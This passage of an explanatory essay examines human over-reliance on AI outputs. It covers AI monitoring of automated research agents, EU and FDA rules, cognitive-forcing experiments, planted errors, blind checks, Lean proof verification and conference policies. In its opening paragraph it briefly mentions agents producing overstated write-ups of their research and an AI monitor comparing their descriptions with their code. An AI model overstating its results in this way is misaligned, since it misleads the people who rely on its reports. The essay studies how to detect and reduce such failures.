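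The work also suggests why AI tools are safer to rely on when their output has a clear score. The agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for anyone to examine closely, but people didn't have to judge each one by how convincing it sounded. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing the result, and an AI monitor compared the description with the code. This leaves less room for overstated write-ups like those Epoch AI found when it tested agents on AI research.

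In TASTE, by contrast, the only available standard was the opinion of researchers who often disagreed. If an agent proposed 1,601 research directions, people would have to make a hard judgement about each one, and they could easily start accepting whatever read well.

Expert judgement is still needed when a benchmark scores the work, but experts can concentrate on whether the benchmark measures the right thing. If it doesn't, the mistake affects every method chosen with it. Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, notes that such tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. There is also no benchmark for a fault that no one has thought of, just as an engineer's list omits hazards that no one foresaw.

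Most safety work combines tasks whose results a computer can check with tasks that need an engineer's judgment. A computer can check whether a shutdown valve closes within two seconds in a simulation, but an engineer has to decide whether the simulation includes the situations that matter. If an AI does well on the first kind of task, a team could easily trust it too much on the second.

### What the law requires

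The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses over-reliance, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI safety components in electricity supply. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Such instructions are closer to the informative documentation for the invented agent Tansy than to a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

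Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since training about it only partly protected Skitka's students. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could have a trained overseer, clear instructions and a working stop button without knowing whether the overseer notices errors.

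For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, the article generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals, but they shared a screen and the second person also had arithmetic to do. Separate checks should work better, as long as the second person doesn't relax because someone else has already looked.

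These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An engineer's use of a general chatbot to draft a HAZOP would probably fall outside both groups, even if the plant depended on the result. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

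The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for clinicians as a medical device if it analyses medical images. Software that gives recommendations based on other medical information can be exempt, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so don't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA has reasoned that clinicians are unlikely to have time for such a review in an emergency.

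In January 2026, the agency relaxed its guidance on software that offers a single recommendation instead of several options. It said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option was clinically appropriate and the software met the other conditions.

The exemption makes sense if clinicians review the software's recommendations. But it depends on whether the software lets them do so, and a clinician who could check a recommendation may still follow a wrong one, as physicians did in the 2025 chatbot trial.

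## Which measures reduce over-reliance, and what do they cost?

Designers can make clinicians and other users more likely to check a tool's advice by adding a step that makes them think before accepting it. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*, a term from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 US adults recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

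Each participant tried two of six set-ups. One had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure. In the other three, which used forcing, participants had to either answer before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

| Set-up | Picked the right ingredient, all questions | Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
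|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The three forcing designs led people to follow fewer wrong suggestions, but restored less than half of the accuracy lost to those suggestions. All three worked about equally well.

Forcing made no real difference to accuracy over all the questions. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. Chance could explain that drop, but if it is real, forcing also made people reject good advice. If p is the share of questions the AI gets wrong, forcing would then improve accuracy only when

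19 × p > 5 × (1 − p), so p > 0.21

With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by almost 4 points.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked the most effective designs least. Their evidence is mainly a correlation, in that people who did better when the system's suggestions were wrong tended to trust and like it less. Average liking was 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The half of participants who most enjoyed hard thinking did trust and like the forcing designs significantly less, even though forcing reduced their over-reliance from 77% to 57%. If scientists resemble this group, they may switch forcing off even when it helps them.

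Cognitive forcing can also reduce over-reliance on the plans that many AI agents write before they start a task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Some first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a key step changed, some both and some neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort, but participants found the what-if questions more helpful.

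This version would suit the biologist, who can't do a week's analysis herself before reading the agent's. She could spend two minutes asking what the agent's plan assumes about the sequencing days.

Other attempts to extend forcing have failed. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), participants had to write their own response before seeing the AI's. This did not reduce the harm from the AI's invented content, and participants relied on the AI more once the step was removed, perhaps because they were tired of the extra work. The paper recommends using forcing only when the AI isn't highly confident.

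Having users answer before they see the AI's answer may do little to reduce over-reliance if the AI then argues against their answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found about as much over-reliance among people who answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs as among people who saw an ordinary explanation.

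Experiments with experts are rare. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, radiologists diagnosed prostate cancer from MRI scans, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final decision. They did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone, because they rejected too much of its advice. Requiring experts to commit to an answer before they see the AI's prediction could lead them to reject even more, since it gives them an opinion to defend.

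### Wording and warnings

Changing the wording of an answer takes the user almost no extra time. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which 404 people answered medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more accurately themselves. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

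The accuracy gain suggests that people became more sceptical mainly of wrong answers. That depends on the AI expressing doubt when its answers are more likely to be wrong. If it began every answer with "I'm not sure", people would reject good and bad advice alike. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to compute for LLMs than for older predictive models. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence score when the AI was unsure made no detectable difference.

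Describing a risk without telling the user what to do can also help. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, clinicians and lay people read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers varied the race and religion of the man in crisis, and gave some participants advice from an AI that was biased against Black and Muslim men. When the AI recommended calling the police, both groups did so more often for those men. When it only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased. For a similar reason, physicians in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) were shown predicted outcomes instead of recommended treatments.

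Softer wording probably also makes experts less likely to follow good advice. It suits decisions where the expert has knowledge the tool lacks, but is less suitable where the tool is usually right and the expert usually isn't.

General warnings, such as the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment, have done little to reduce over-reliance. The traffic-light signals in Qazi and colleagues' 2026 trial worked better, probably because they varied with each recommendation, so physicians knew where to look.

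### Training

Training takes hours once instead of minutes every time, but experts must still apply it months later without reminders. Physicians in the 2025 chatbot trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse when given flawed advice.

Studies of medical training that didn't involve AI also had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had learnt about cognitive errors diagnosed written cases more accurately. In another study, training medical students to use cognitive forcing did not reduce their errors. The cases in the first study tested the same errors the training had covered, so training may help most when it is specific. A biologist who has learnt to look for batch effects can check the agent's report for them, while one who has learnt only that AI makes mistakes has nothing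 specific to check and may just become warier of everything.

Telling the radiologists in the prostate study how well they had been doing did not significantly improve their decisions. They received figures for their own accuracy, the AI's, and their accuracy with its help, but such averages don't show which advice to reject.

### Planted errors

Airport security staff almost never see the weapons they look for, so some X-ray machines add images of weapons to pictures of real bags. A company could similarly add deliberate errors to AI outputs.

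The engineer with the improved tool reviewed 5,000 outputs a year, ten of which were wrong, and caught only five of the errors. Suppose her company secretly adds 50 outputs with known errors. Her workload rises by 1%, but she now meets about six times as many errors, which should help her stay alert. The company also learns how good she is at catching them. Without the planted errors, it would know only that she had found five, not how many she had missed. If she catches 30 of the 50 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 45% and 74%.

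The evidence that planted errors keep people alert to an AI's real errors is indirect. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's flight simulations, people caught more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing than when it stayed constant. Planted errors would similarly stop a checker from coming to believe that nothing goes wrong.

Somebody has to write convincing errors, keep a list of them and remove every one before anyone uses the outputs. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high. The planted errors could also make the engineer so suspicious that she rejects correct outputs, so the company should count those rejections too.

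### Cheaper and more independent checks

The measures so far try to make people more careful. It may be more effective to give them a better check.

*Tests with known answers* show whether a tool makes a particular kind of mistake. The biologist could build one from her own data. Suppose the laboratory sequenced her untreated mice on two different days. She gives the agent only the data from those mice and labels the ones from the second day "treated". The agent should find no effect, or warn that the groups differ by sequencing day. If it confidently reports a treatment effect, she knows not to trust it to distinguish treatment effects from sequencing-day differences in the real analysis. The test might take her half an hour. A single pass would be weak evidence of reliability, by the earlier arithmetic for spot checks. She would have no reason to stop using the agent for plots if it failed.

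*Links to exact passages* make citations quicker to check. Finding the relevant sentence in a 30-page paper might take 20 minutes, while reading a highlighted passage takes one. The links are unlikely to cause much under-reliance, because the passage usually shows whether the claim is right. But a sentence can mislead out of context, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment on sources never opened a link. Breaking the work into steps may also make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues on using this approach to help people check AI-assisted data analysis.

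*A second analyst working blind* does the analysis without seeing the agent's result. If the agent and the analyst each get 10 of 100 yes/no questions wrong, and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on only one question on average. If the analyst instead reads the agent's report first and accepts half of its errors, five wrong answers go undetected.

Blind analysis takes the analyst the week that the agent was supposed to save. The laboratory also needs time to investigate disagreements. The analyst and the agent will disagree on 18 of the 100 questions, and the agent will be right on nine of those. A laboratory that always sided with the analyst would discard those nine correct answers and be no more accurate than if it had never used the agent. If the samples are mislabelled, the two analyses will also tend to agree on the same wrong answer.

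Second opinions can reduce over-reliance without anyone having to repeat all the work. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that they did this without increasing under-reliance when people could choose whether to ask for a second opinion and the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. The paper suggests that people asked more often when the AI was wrong.

*Review by a colleague who didn't prompt the tool* requires even fewer resources. The biologist wrote the request, knows what she hoped to find and has read the agent's replies for an hour. A colleague who hasn't done any of this may notice that she assumed the answer in her request. The colleague should see the request and the data as well as the report, and ideally note what could have gone wrong before reading the conclusion. This advice is based more on common sense than on experiments. A reviewer who doesn't know the project may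 object to choices that were right.

### When a computer can check every step

Mathematics has the strongest check available for AI outputs. People or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof as formal code in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and a few basic assumptions, called axioms. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds.

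Until recently, formally verifying proofs took too much labor for most work. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took some 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results.

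The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but uses a set of numbers that includes zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false and nobody could prove it.

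A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous. If someone accidentally added a condition that no numbers can meet, the theorem would be true and a proof would pass, but it would have no bearing on Fermat's problem.

Readers can also assume that a proof covers more than it does. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. But a reader who took a paper as proven because it "comes with Lean code" would be judging it by appearances, as with a typeset report.

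The verification of the Riemann hypothesis shows what a thorough check involves. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof, found with Claude. Reading it at one line a second would take a person more than six months without sleep. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, using four questions that Buzzard had set out.

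| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

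The first answer relied on human judgement. It was more trustworthy because Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded the statement to suit the proof.

Independent checkers matter because Lean itself can have faults, such as a recent bug in its logic that Buzzard mentions. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also confirms that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra axiom that assumed the result. One independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

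Most people will still take the result on trust. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority. Hardwig would probably not object, because the chain of trust ends in checks that others have run and that anyone with a large enough computer can repeat.

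The biologist can use only part of this. She could formally prove that her code never drops a mouse's record when it joins two tables, but not that someone labelled the tubes correctly or that the treatment activates the gene.

### When is a check worth making?

Since most outputs can't come with a proof, experts have to decide which ones to check. By the earlier rule, a check is worth making when p × d × L is greater than c, the time the check takes. Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, and L is the loss avoided by finding it. If repairing the error would still take ten of the 40 hours at stake, L is 30 hours.

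Suppose a check takes an hour and finds 80% of errors, and the expert thinks 2% of outputs are wrong. If an error would waste 40 hours, the check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 40 = 0.64 hours on average, which is less than the hour it takes, so it isn't worth doing. If an error would waste 400 hours, the check saves 6.4 hours on average and is worth doing.

The rule gives bad advice if the expert misjudges the chance of error.

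| Loss avoided | Average saving if 2% are wrong | If 10% are wrong | If 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 0.64 hours | 3.2 hours | 0.03 hours |
| 400 hours | 6.4 hours | 32 hours | 0.32 hours |

She should check both kinds of output if the true error rate is 10%, and neither if it is 0.1%. At 10%, she loses an average of 2.2 hours for each 40-hour case she doesn't check.

She can partly protect herself against a wrong estimate by working out the error rate above which checking saves time on average, which is c / (d × L). This threshold is about 3% for the 40-hour loss and 0.3% for the 400-hour loss. She then needs to judge only whether the true rate is above it, ideally from tests on cases like hers. She should also check some outputs at random even when she estimates that the rate is below the threshold, because otherwise she may never find out that her estimate is wrong.

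The simple rule also assumes that checks never reject a correct output. If a check wrongly rejects a share f of correct outputs, and each rejection costs R hours, it is worth making only when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R

If the check rejects 10% of correct outputs and each rejection wastes 60 hours, the right-hand side for the 400-hour loss is 1 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 60 = 6.9 hours, more than the 6.4 hours saved. An expert who applied this check to every output would lose time overall, even though she caught most of the errors.

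### Rules for institutions

Individual experts may skip checks that would mainly benefit others. A researcher gains from an extra paper, but reviewers and readers bear much of the burden if it is wrong. Institutions can change this by requiring authors to do more before they submit.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is experimenting with such rules for 2027. Its committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI but must disclose it. Each can submit at most five papers, and the conference publishes all submissions with the authors' names.

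Every STOC paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the results and the main ideas behind the proofs. The *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The video tests whether an author understands the work, not whether the work is correct. It should still discourage over-reliance, because an author who has to explain a proof has a reason to read it closely and may find a gap. But an author could use AI to rehearse a convincing explanation, and reviewers can't question a recording. A short live interview would be harder to prepare for but would take more of the reviewers' time.

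Watching every video once would take STOC's committee roughly 700 hours, or about seven for each of its 99 members. The conference's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. The limit of five papers did not prevent the increase, though there might have been more submissions without it.

The rule could also lead reviewers to reject correct work, since a good researcher may be a poor speaker. An AI may also find a correct proof before anyone can explain it. KIberblick noted that nobody had yet understood the Riemann proof when the Lean community certified it. A conference that wants talks people can learn from can reasonably reject such a paper, but the rejection wouldn't be evidence against the proof.

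Disclosure rules require less of authors. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned AI-written text in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announces that the conference will now allow such text if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for the work. Disclosure shows reviewers where to look more closely, but it doesn't require anyone to check anything. If reviewers mark down every paper that discloses AI use, they will reject some good papers and give authors a reason to hide that use.
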